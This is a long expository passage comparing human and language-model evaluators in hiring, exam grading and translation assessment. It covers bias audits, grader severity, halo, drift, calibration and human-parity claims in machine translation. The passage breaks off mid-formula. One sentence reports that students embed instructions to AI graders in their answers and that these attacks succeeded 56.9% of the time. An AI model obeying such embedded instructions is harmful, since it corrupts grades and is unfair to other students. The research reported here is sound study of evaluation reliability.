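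The direction of the bias also depended on the test. Models tended to favour women when they had to choose a candidate, but followed male stereotypes when they wrote freely. In an experiment on social class, they chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between male and female candidates at all. That may be the right response, but it left the model without a score on the hiring test.

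A model that favours women in hiring decisions can still estimate higher salaries for men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. All five estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged $899 higher for men, although it had favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback audit.

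Part of the salary gap came from the male versions using words such as "decisive" and the female versions using words such as "empathetic". When only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter still gave the male version a higher estimate, but only one of four acting as a senior expert did.

These disagreements matter because New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and some buyers compare models by their scores on a fairness test. A single audit can detect a particular bias in a model, but it can't establish that the model is generally less biased than a competitor.

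### Easier to fix, easier to copy

A model's bias is much easier to measure than a recruiter's. Mullainathan notes that researchers who study people must set up controlled situations in the real world, while those who study an algorithm can change the input and observe the result. Kline and colleagues had to send their applications over many months and monitor phone numbers and email addresses for replies. Anyone with access to a model can run thousands of pairs of résumés through it and repeat the test after every update.

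Bias in an algorithm may also be easier to correct than bias in people. Mullainathan writes that his résumé audit found bias on average but did not show which firms were at fault, and that training people to recognise their implicit biases appears to have only a modest effect. He and his colleagues had already built a prototype that would fix the bias they found in a medical algorithm, and the algorithm's manufacturer had built one too.

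Language models are harder to correct than that example suggests. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, the later GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61, and then GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap, but alignment training also increased the disability penalty. Instructions may not be enough either. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which simple prompts against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job. Removing names before the model reads a résumé would eliminate their effect, but pronouns, memberships and descriptive wording can still reveal who the applicant is.

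The uniformity that makes a model easy to test also lets its bias spread. An applicant who meets a prejudiced recruiter can apply elsewhere, and the human audits suggest that many other employers would treat them more fairly. Suppose an applicant has a 23% chance of a callback from each of ten employers who decide independently. The chance of at least one callback is 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or about 93%. If all ten used the same model and it gave the same answer each time, the chance would still be 23%. Real jobs and prompts differ, so the true figure would be between the two.

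Switching to a different model might not help much, because Wang and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in models from different developers. A model's arbitrary reactions to particular names could also be a problem, even if they produce no average gap between groups, because an applicant with an unlucky name could get the same reaction at every company that uses the model.

Some employers have a recruiter review the model's recommendations, but the recruiter may not be an independent check. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people who reviewed them.

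## Essay and exam graders: severity, drift and disagreement

Researchers have studied the errors of human graders for about a century, and exam boards routinely check for them. The same checks work on language models and can reveal errors missed by the usual comparison, which measures only how closely a model's marks follow a person's.

Human graders often disagree about the same exam. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a German experiment in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exams using a model solution but no marking scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. In another German experiment, a marking scheme reduced the spread from 5.25 points to 2.94.

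Averaging many graders makes a large difference. In a 1968 study, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 is perfect, but the average of all 17 reached 0.96. The second figure follows from the first by the Spearman–Brown formula, where *n* is the number of graders and *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = (17 × 0.58) / (1 + 16 × 0.58) ≈ 0.96

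A claim that a model "agrees with human graders" therefore means little until we know whether the model was compared with one grader or with the average of many.

### Severity, halo and drift

Severity is a grader's general tendency to give lower marks than others for the same work. Halo occurs when one impression affects all the sub-scores, as when a grader who admires an essay's style also gives it high marks for grammar and argument. Drift is a change in a grader's standards over time. Posner mentions a familiar example in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, where the marks a grader gives to the first exam in a batch influence the marks given to later ones. Exam boards look for drift by mixing in exams with known scores, without telling the graders which ones they are.

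A grader with a low average might be severe or might have received weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational measurement, separates the two by estimating everything that affects a mark at once. In a simplified form:

log (chance of a given mark / chance of the next mark down) = essay quality − grader severity − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of reaching that mark

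Researchers also use the model to measure halo. They subtract the marks it predicts from the marks the grader gave, then check whether these differences are correlated across criteria.

Generalizability theory, another standard tool, splits the variance in marks by source. Some of it comes from real differences between essays, which an exam should measure. The rest comes from differences in graders' severity, disagreements about particular essays, and graders who would mark the same essay differently on another occasion.

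### Twelve models and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used these tools to audit 12 language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The sample had 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP. The models scored each essay at least three times. Getting 12 people to do this would be very hard, but the whole audit cost about $460 in model fees.

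An ENEM essay can get up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a total of 1,000. These are the results for half of the models:

| Model | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

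All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, so the models look about equally good by this measure. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 219 points lower than Llama 3.3 did.

Correlation can't detect severity because of how we calculate it. If *x* is the human mark and *y* the model's, the formula is:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

The formula subtracts each grader's own average, x̄ or ȳ, before comparing the marks. Taking 20 points off every mark also takes 20 points off the average, so the correlation stays the same. Suppose that a person and two models mark five essays, and the pass mark is 50:

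| Essay | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Correlation with the person | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Number of passes | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Two graders' marks can correlate very highly even when one grader is consistently more generous. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, compared Claude's marks on 20 handwritten exams with his own. The correlation was 0.97, but Claude was more generous by 0.68 marks out of 20, enough to change the result for a student near the pass mark. Weighted kappa, the other common measure, falls when one grader is harsher, but doesn't show which one or by how much.

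The ENEM essays came from practice websites that don't document who graded them, so it is uncertain how harsh the models were by the exam's official standard. The 219-point difference between the two models doesn't depend on the human grades. The correlations may look low partly because the human scores are noisy.

The ASAP essays allow a better comparison with people, because two trained graders marked each one independently. On each of the four essay sets, the two graders' averages differed by 1% of the score range or less, while the most and least severe models were 15% to 33% apart. Eleven models will usually have a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the graders. All 11 models were harsher than the graders on all four sets.

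This compares trained graders with models that had only a written rubric, so it doesn't show how much untrained people would have differed. The models' order of severity changed considerably when Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, but hardly changed with a paraphrase of the Portuguese one.

Sunkavalli tested whether such large differences in severity distort rankings of models by their agreement with people. The test removed each model's average severity and ranked the models again by weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs changed places, but the largest change was 0.029, and chance alone could produce changes of up to 0.107. The test would have missed any real effect smaller than about 0.11.

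### Consistent but not accurate

For the ENEM essays, Sunkavalli split the variance of the total scores as follows:

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7 |
| Severity of the model | 16.7 |
| Models disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3 |
| The same model scoring the same essay again | 7.8 |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5 |
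| Models being harsher on particular topics | 1.0 |

Only 7.8% came from repeated scoring. Researchers summarise this kind of consistency as dependability, where *k* is the number of times a model scores each essay:

dependability = essay variance / (essay variance + repeat variance / *k*)

With the averages in the table, a single scoring has a dependability of 56.7 / (56.7 + 7.8), or 0.88, and the average of three scorings has 0.96. The formula doesn't include severity, so a model could take 189 points off every essay and still have perfect dependability.

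Sunkavalli had also predicted that the models' errors would be no larger than the typical difference between two trained graders. The best model met this standard on only one of the four ASAP sets. On another, its typical error was 3.54 points, while the two human graders typically differed by 1.88.

### New versions and long conversations

A human grader's standards usually drift gradually. A model's can change overnight, when its developer replaces it with a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays:

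| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, the second group would appear to have done 133 points worse. All the models ran on one company's platform, so some of the change could come from the platform's software rather than the models.

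Sunkavalli had expected "silent drift", in which a new version changes severity but not agreement with human scores, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. Schools can detect such changes more directly by having both versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, though the 19-point change needed about 100. This check requires access to the old version, and Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the audit.

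Models can also drift within a single conversation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 student reports. In one condition, the model graded each report in a new conversation; in the others, it graded them one after another, with all its earlier gradings still in the conversation. Keeping the earlier gradings significantly changed the marks. Grading in alphabetical or reverse order produced similar marks overall, but the student rankings from the two orders agreed only moderately (intraclass correlation 0.53), so when a report was graded may have affected its mark.

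The University of Chicago Law School article points out that AI systems don't tire or drift the way people do. To benefit from this, a school has to start a new conversation for each exam and keep using the same version of the system.

### A halo comparison that reversed

The audit's results on halo show how easily a comparison between people and models can go wrong. Sunkavalli first compared the models' halo on the ENEM essays with that of trained graders on two of the ASAP sets. After adjusting for essay quality and severity, the models' sub-scores correlated at 0.26 on average, compared with 0.15 for the graders. This difference narrowly met the pre-registered standard for concluding that models have more halo.

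However, the essays, language and criteria were all different. Sunkavalli then had the models score the same two ASAP sets on the same criteria as the people, and the result reversed:

| | Models (median) | First trained grader | Second trained grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

No model had more halo than the more affected of the two human graders. The human graders' halo figures had also risen, although their marks had not changed, because the calculation now included the models. The measure therefore depends heavily on who else is in the analysis. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that he might not have run the second check if the first result had been different.

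Scoring each criterion in a separate request is a practical remedy for halo. When six of the cheaper models did this, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier scores, whereas a person still remembers the rest of the essay when moving to the next criterion.

### Calibrating a harsh grader

If a model grades every essay 100 points too harshly, a school can correct this by adding 100 points to each score. To find the right number, the school has people grade a sample of "anchor" essays and compares their scores with the model's. Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the sample. The models' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A correction that also stretched or compressed the scale reduced it to 154.

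Much of the error remained because calibration removes a model's severity but not its disagreements with human graders about particular essays. The remaining error matters most near a pass mark. Judged by the human scores, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays when the pass mark was 600. After calibration with 100 anchor essays, it still wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the human scores.

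A single correction also works only if a model is equally harsh on good and bad essays. On ENEM, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Some essays are in the top fifth because a human grader was unusually generous, and any second grader would probably give them a lower mark.

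Sunkavalli checked for this on ASAP by using one human grader's marks to group the essays and the other's to measure the models' errors. The pattern persisted on two sets, disappeared on the third and reversed on the fourth, so a school would have to test for it on its own exam.

### Comparing a model with an average of two people

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) studied a computer-vision exam in which 570 students wrote code. Two people graded every exam independently, and their totals differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. The best of the 171 combinations of model and prompt, which used Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 points.

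The model is compared with the average of two people's marks, while each person is compared with the other's single mark. This favours the model, because averaging cancels some of the errors in the two marks. The model's higher agreement therefore doesn't show that it agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

We can work out the size of this advantage. Suppose that each person's mark is the true mark plus an independent error with variance σ². The variances of the two differences are then:

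one person minus another: σ² + σ² = 2σ²

a third person minus the average of the first two: σ² + σ²/2 = 1.5σ²

If the errors follow a bell curve, the average difference is proportional to the square root of the variance, so a third grader would differ from the average of the other two graders' scores by √(1.5/2), or about 0.87, of the difference between those two. On this exam that is about 2.26 points, compared with 2.61 between the two graders, so an ordinary third grader would appear more accurate without being any better. Even a perfect grader would differ from the two graders' average by about 1.31 points, because that average contains errors.

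Habibullah and colleagues corrected for this with a paired third-grader test, which compares the model with each person separately. For student *i*, with human marks G₁ and G₂:

*d*ᵢ = ½(|AIᵢ − G₁ᵢ| + |AIᵢ − G₂ᵢ|) − |G₁ᵢ − G₂ᵢ|

Suppose the two people gave 25 and 29. If the model gave 26, its differences from them are 1 and 3, which average 2. The people differed by 4, so *d* is 2 − 4 = −2. If the model gave 33, its differences average 6 and *d* is 6 − 4 = +2. For a third person as noisy as the first two, *d* would average zero over many students. A negative average means the model disagreed with the people less than they disagreed with each other.

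| Model, neutral prompt | Difference from the human average | Average *d* | Compared with a human grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.64 | −0.54 | Closer agreement |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | −0.37 | Closer agreement |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | +0.19 | No clear difference |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | +1.13 | Worse agreement |

The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Flash runs from −0.71 to −0.36, so it still has an advantage on the fairer test. GPT-5.5's figure of 2.43 was below the human figure of 2.61 but above the 2.26 we would expect from a third person, so it has no advantage on that test.

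Gemini 3 Flash's result slightly overstates its accuracy because it was the best of many combinations tested on the same students. But a second exam, in machine learning, gave similar results. On that exam, the two people who graded each of 1,038 students differed by 5.13 points on a scale of about 65, and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from their average by 3.40 points.

Habibullah and colleagues point out that closer agreement makes a model more reliable but not more correct. The human standard also varied. Across the exam's ten fixed pairs of graders, the average difference within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points, so a model could look better than one pair and much worse than another.

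### A "strict grader" instruction

All these results came from a prompt that told the model to be "strict but fair". Habibullah and colleagues also tried a harsher prompt, of a kind an instructor might well write. It called the model a harsh teaching assistant, told it to give the lowest defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

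On the computer-vision exam, the instruction took 14 of 17 open-weight models out of the usable range, which the researchers defined as an average error below 8 points out of 35. Three models practically stopped grading, with average marks of 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B and 0.56 for GLM-4-9B. Larger models were not reliably less affected.

The closed models became harsher but stayed within the usable range. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75.

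When the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept the other two sentences, Mistral Small still had an average error of 25 points, so the word "harsh" was not the main problem. The ban on partial credit alone made two of three models stop grading. It also contradicted the prompt's rubric, which included partial marks. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero came with an explanation that listed partial credit.

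This conflict doesn't fully explain the failures. If it did, removing the detailed breakdown of marks should have helped, but the models did even worse without it.

On the machine-learning exam, the same instruction made ten models worse and seven better. Most of the models had been too generous on that exam, so the extra harshness cancelled some of their error. A school that tested the instruction only on this exam might conclude that it improves grading.

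Nobody told the human graders to withhold partial credit, so the experiment can't show whether people would have coped better with that instruction. A teaching assistant could at least ask how to reconcile it with a rubric that awards partial credit.

Students can also try to influence an AI grader by putting instructions to it in their answers. Nagl cites tests in which such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average against models that graded with a rubric.

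Fine-tuning made the models much less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 examples of human marking from the two exams. On students whose work was not in the training data, the harsh prompts then changed the models' average error by at most 0.32 points. By the third-grader test, the models were also more reliable than a human grader in nine of ten cases. Their remaining errors tended to be on the exams where the two human graders disagreed most, so a human reviewer would be least dependable on the exams where a second opinion is most needed.

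### A professor grading the same exam twice

Some exams have no second grader, so the only human comparison is the same professor grading again later. In *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026), Posner and five other law professors compared GPT-5's marks on final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations with their colleagues' marks and their own. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the six, explains in ABA Journal's *Generative AI Is Now Capable of Grading Law School Exams* (2026) that they chose simple methods so that any law professor could use them.

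Nagl reports on a study of 205 student exams. GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it did not. Asking it to score each part of the rubric separately brought no improvement.

The University of Chicago Law School says the agreement sometimes approaches that of a professor who re-grades the same exams. The evidence for this is thin, because a professor re-graded only one question. On that question, the two sets of human marks were closer to each other than to GPT-5's. The difference was not statistically significant, but with one question, the study could easily have missed a real one. Schwarcz himself said in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Can Grade Law School Exams About As Well As Professors* (2025) that "we don't yet know" whether AI grades exams as reliably as people.

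The rubric may give GPT-5 some of the professors' personal standards as well as helping it to recognise good answers. A model that measured only the quality all professors recognise could have a correlation of no more than about √0.58, or 0.76, with a single professor like those in the 1968 study. A figure of 0.93 suggests that the rubric did pass on personal standards, or that these professors graded more reliably than those in 1968. Posner says a more detailed rubric brings the model closer to a particular professor's approach but leaves less room to reward an unexpected answer.

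*GradeLegal* (Nagl, 2026), a study of German law exams, also found that GPT-5 agreed more closely with human marks when it was given a sample solution and a rubric. Weighted kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, the same as between human markers, and from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law. However, there were only 16 public-law exams, and the same documents lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the human marks.

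A model can miss a fatal mistake even when it has a rubric. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three answers that the exam committee had given 8 to 37 points and failed for fundamental errors.

Disagreement between examiners can be legitimate, rather than noise that a model should remove. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the three disputed Thai bar exam answers reached the correct conclusion but omitted the decisive section of the law, and the marking regulations didn't cover that case. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of 26 language models, 22 gave marks in or near the range of the first two examiners, and none consistently marked like the third. Choosing a model by its agreement with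 the average examiner would favour the majority view, even though the regulations allowed both.

Severity matters less when a law school ranks its students against each other, because a model that takes the same number of points off every exam leaves the order unchanged. Jack Graves, a law professor who grades with ChatGPT, says in ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams* that consistency is the main concern when grading on a curve. He lets the model grade first and then spot-checks its marks. Schwarcz recommends that professors grade the exams themselves before asking a model to look for discrepancies. Schwarcz's order gives a more independent check, because graders are drawn towards a mark they have already seen, according to research cited by Nagl.

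## Translators and the people who mark their errors

Research on machine translation needs translators to produce the versions that a system has to match, and evaluators to judge which version is better. Poor translators and careless evaluators can each make a system look better than it is, and both played a part in a dispute over whether machines had caught up with human translators.

### The 2018 claim

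Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, reported that Microsoft's system had reached human parity. Intuitively, this means that a bilingual person would judge the machine's translation to be as good as a human one. Hassan and colleagues defined parity statistically, as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for a system's translations of a set of texts and their scores for human translations of the same texts.

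The evaluators were bilingual crowd workers. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues said the result applied only to this set of texts and these human translations, and the system still made mistakes.

Even with their caution, the definition makes human parity easier to reach when the evaluation is poor. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and a small or noisy test is more likely to miss a real one. A stricter test would set in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the real difference is smaller.

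### Whole articles, professional evaluators and original texts

Microsoft released its data, so other researchers could evaluate the same translations. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators choose between the human version and Microsoft's. The translators judged some texts as isolated sentences and others as whole news articles, which averaged about eight sentences. One group saw the Chinese source and judged accuracy, while the other saw only the translations and judged which was better English.

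| Judged on | Shown as | Preferred human (%) | Preferred machine (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentences | 41.4 | 49.5 | 9.1 |
| Accuracy | Articles | 52.0 | 37.0 | 11.0 |
| English | Sentences | 51.0 | 31.7 | 17.3 |
| English | Articles | 49.5 | 22.0 | 28.5 |

Läubli and colleagues left out the ties and compared the remaining choices with coin tosses, as in the test of the résumé pairs. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators preferred the human version in 86 of 189 choices, which could easily be chance. When judging the accuracy of whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, a statistically significant preference. On accuracy, the system had therefore reached human parity when professionals read single sentences, but not when they read whole articles.

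One reason is that the system translated each sentence separately. In an article about a new app, the human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car". The system translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. An evaluator who sees only one of these sentences can't notice the inconsistency.

The choice of texts also favoured the machine. Only half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the test were originally Chinese. The others came from English news that had been translated into Chinese, and the system translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that the originally Chinese half had a more varied vocabulary, with a 13% higher ratio of different words to total words.

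Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations. They saw the sentences in their original order, along with the sentences before and after each one. The scores below come from TrueSkill, a method that rates competitors by which one wins each comparison.

| Texts originally in | Evaluators | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
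|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | All five | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Chinese | All five | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese | Professionals | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese | Researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The effect of the original language is better established than the effect of expertise. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings for the originally Chinese sentences, the human translations also scored significantly higher. The evidence for the effect of expertise comes from three researchers and two professionals. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker, so some of the difference may come from knowing English better rather than from training. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did (kappa 0.25 compared with 0.13), although both figures are low.

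WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs the field's main annual competition. In 2019 it switched to texts originally written in the source language and let evaluators see the context. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* that a system that had beaten the human translation from English into Czech in 2018 lost to it under the new rules.

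### Which human translation?

WMT's 2019 evaluation led to three claims that Facebook's system had matched or beaten human translators. For German to English, the evaluators compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the German source. The machine translation scored about as well as a second human translation, which counted as human parity.

Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, suspected that the second human translation had lost marks for being worded differently from the reference. The reference resembled the machine's version (35.9 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences) more than it resembled the other human translation (21.9). Toral had two translators compare all three versions with the German source. These are the results without ties:

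| Comparison | Preferred the first (%) | Preferred the second (%) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and machine | 48 | 52 | No |
| Second human translation and machine | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Second human translation and reference | 59 | 41 | Yes |

The machine was therefore on par with one human translation but clearly worse than another. A third evaluator, who was not a translator, preferred the machine to both. Toral also rejected the claim of human parity for English to Russian. For English to German, WMT had found the machine better than the human translation, but Toral found no significant difference.

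The quality of the human translation also mattered in the Chinese case. Toral and colleagues had found errors in Microsoft's human translations, such as "Take a look of" and "Los Angles", and suspected that the translators were inexperienced or that the text was poorly corrected machine output. For their 2020 paper, Läubli and colleagues ordered a second translation of the originally Chinese articles from another agency, which had a native English speaker check it.

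Professional translators who read whole articles preferred the new human translation to Microsoft's machine translation on accuracy by 50% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. By the statistical definition, the machine had reached human parity again, even with better evaluators and full context. But the professionals preferred the English of the human translation by 61% to 18%.

An error analysis helps explain this. One of the researchers, who is bilingual, classified the errors in 150 sentences without knowing which translation was which. The table gives the number of sentences with at least one error of each kind.

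| Kind of error | First human | Second human | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word that affects the meaning | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The second human translation left out far more of the meaning than the other two, probably because the editor cut content to make the English read well. Microsoft's system chose more wrong words and made more word-order mistakes. Even the better human translation had errors in more than half of its sentences, though only one person did the counting.

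### Where human translations rank now

The systems in these disputes are now old, and WMT has adopted much of what the critics asked for. In 2025 it used original texts, whole documents and professional annotators. It also chose news articles, social media posts and speech that it expected to be hard for machines. WMT groups systems into clusters by whether their scores differ significantly. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the winning cluster for only six of 15 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, was in the winning cluster for 14.

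This is much stronger evidence than the 2018 result. In the other nine language pairs, the human translation was significantly worse than the best system, so the machine's lead doesn't depend on a failure to find a difference. The result still applies only to the translators WMT hired.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses an LLM judge to rank translations, and distinguishes between translations that people wrote from scratch and machine translations that people corrected. The corrected translations came first or second in all six of their language pairs, with an average rank of 1.3. The ones from scratch had an average rank of 13.3 over seven pairs, in the middle of the table.

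One explanation is that correcting a good machine translation produces better work than translating from scratch. Another is that the LLM judge prefers text that reads as if a machine wrote it. The paper leaves this to the official human evaluation. Automatic scores warrant caution because the year before, in 2025, WMT's automatic scores ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human annotators rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

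Direct comparisons with people are also becoming harder. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, report that ten language pairs in WMT's 2026 evaluation had no human translation, not even a corrected one. They filled the gap with machine translations selected mainly by automatic scores.

### How annotators mark errors

Choosing the better of two translations doesn't show what is wrong with the worse one. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators mark each error in the text, assign it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and call it major or minor. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, proposed weights that researchers now commonly use:

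| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |

They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart.

Suppose that the German sentence "Das Museum ist montags geschlossen, aber der Garten ist kostenlos zugänglich" becomes "The museum is closed on Sundays, but the garden is accessible for nothing.." in English. An annotator might mark three errors:

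| Marked text | Problem | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sundays | "Montags" means "on Mondays" (major) | 5 |
| for nothing | Awkward wording (minor) | 1 |
| .. | Extra full stop (minor punctuation) | 0.1 |
| Total | | 6.1 |

If a second annotator marked the same words but considered the wrong day a minor error, the total would be 2.1. Two annotators can therefore agree on where the errors are and still give very different scores.

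Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to translations from WMT's 2020 competition, with the full documents in view. Their rankings differed considerably from WMT's. For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked second of ten, behind only another human translation, a human translation that WMT's crowd workers had ranked last of nine. For English to German, a human translation that deliberately paraphrased the text rose from tenth place to third. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

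The marks also show how translators' mistakes differed from those of machines. The table gives the average penalty per segment (a short passage of text).

| Kind of error | English–German: human | English–German: machine | Chinese–English: human | Chinese–English: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.296 | 1.285 | 1.687 | 3.218 |
| Grammar | 0.097 | 0.224 | 0.381 | 0.442 |
| Omission | 0.070 | 0.091 | 0.646 | 0.505 |
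| Addition | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| All errors | 0.829 | 2.408 | 3.525 | 5.327 |

The machines mistranslated far more, but the human translators added more material and, when translating from Chinese, also left more out. Freitag and colleagues think translators may sacrifice some accuracy to make a text read well, as the editor of the second Chinese translation apparently did. The table covers systems from 2020, so it is a poor guide to the errors of current models.

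Annotators also differ in severity. For Chinese to English, the most lenient of the six professionals gave an average penalty of 3.50 and the harshest 6.27. That gap is larger than the gap between the human and machine translations. The differences in severity did not distort the ranking much because each annotator marked all ten translations of the same documents. If one annotator had marked the human translations and another the machine translations, the difference in their severity could have decided which scored better.

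### Replacing people with models

Marking errors this way is slow and expensive, so researchers would like language models to do it. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, Apple, October 2026) compared professional annotators with four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

The models' prompt was adapted from the annotators' guidelines. The researchers switched off reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for GPT-OSS, but left Gemini on its default settings, which may have given it an advantage. The models also had to report where each error began and ended by counting characters. At least 80% of these positions didn't match the words the model had quoted, so the researchers searched for the quoted words instead. This change removed an auxiliary demand that has little to do with judging translations.

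One set of texts, from WMT's 2023 evaluation, had three rounds of human marking. A round is a complete pass through the texts, shared among several annotators. To compare scores, Almaghout and colleagues first calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the three human rounds. They then replaced each round in turn with a model's marks, calculated alpha for each new group, and averaged the results:

- **People only:** A, B, C
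- **With the model:** model, B, C; A, model, C; A, B, model

If the average is as high as the figure for people only, the model agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other. Like the third-grader test for exams, this method avoids comparing the model with people's averaged judgements, which are less noisy than any one person's.

With three rounds, however, the method makes a model look closer to people than it is. Each mixed group contains three pairs, and one of them still consists of two human rounds. If *h* is the typical agreement between two human rounds and *m* the agreement between a model and a human round, the mixed groups will average roughly:

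(*h* + 2*m*) / 3

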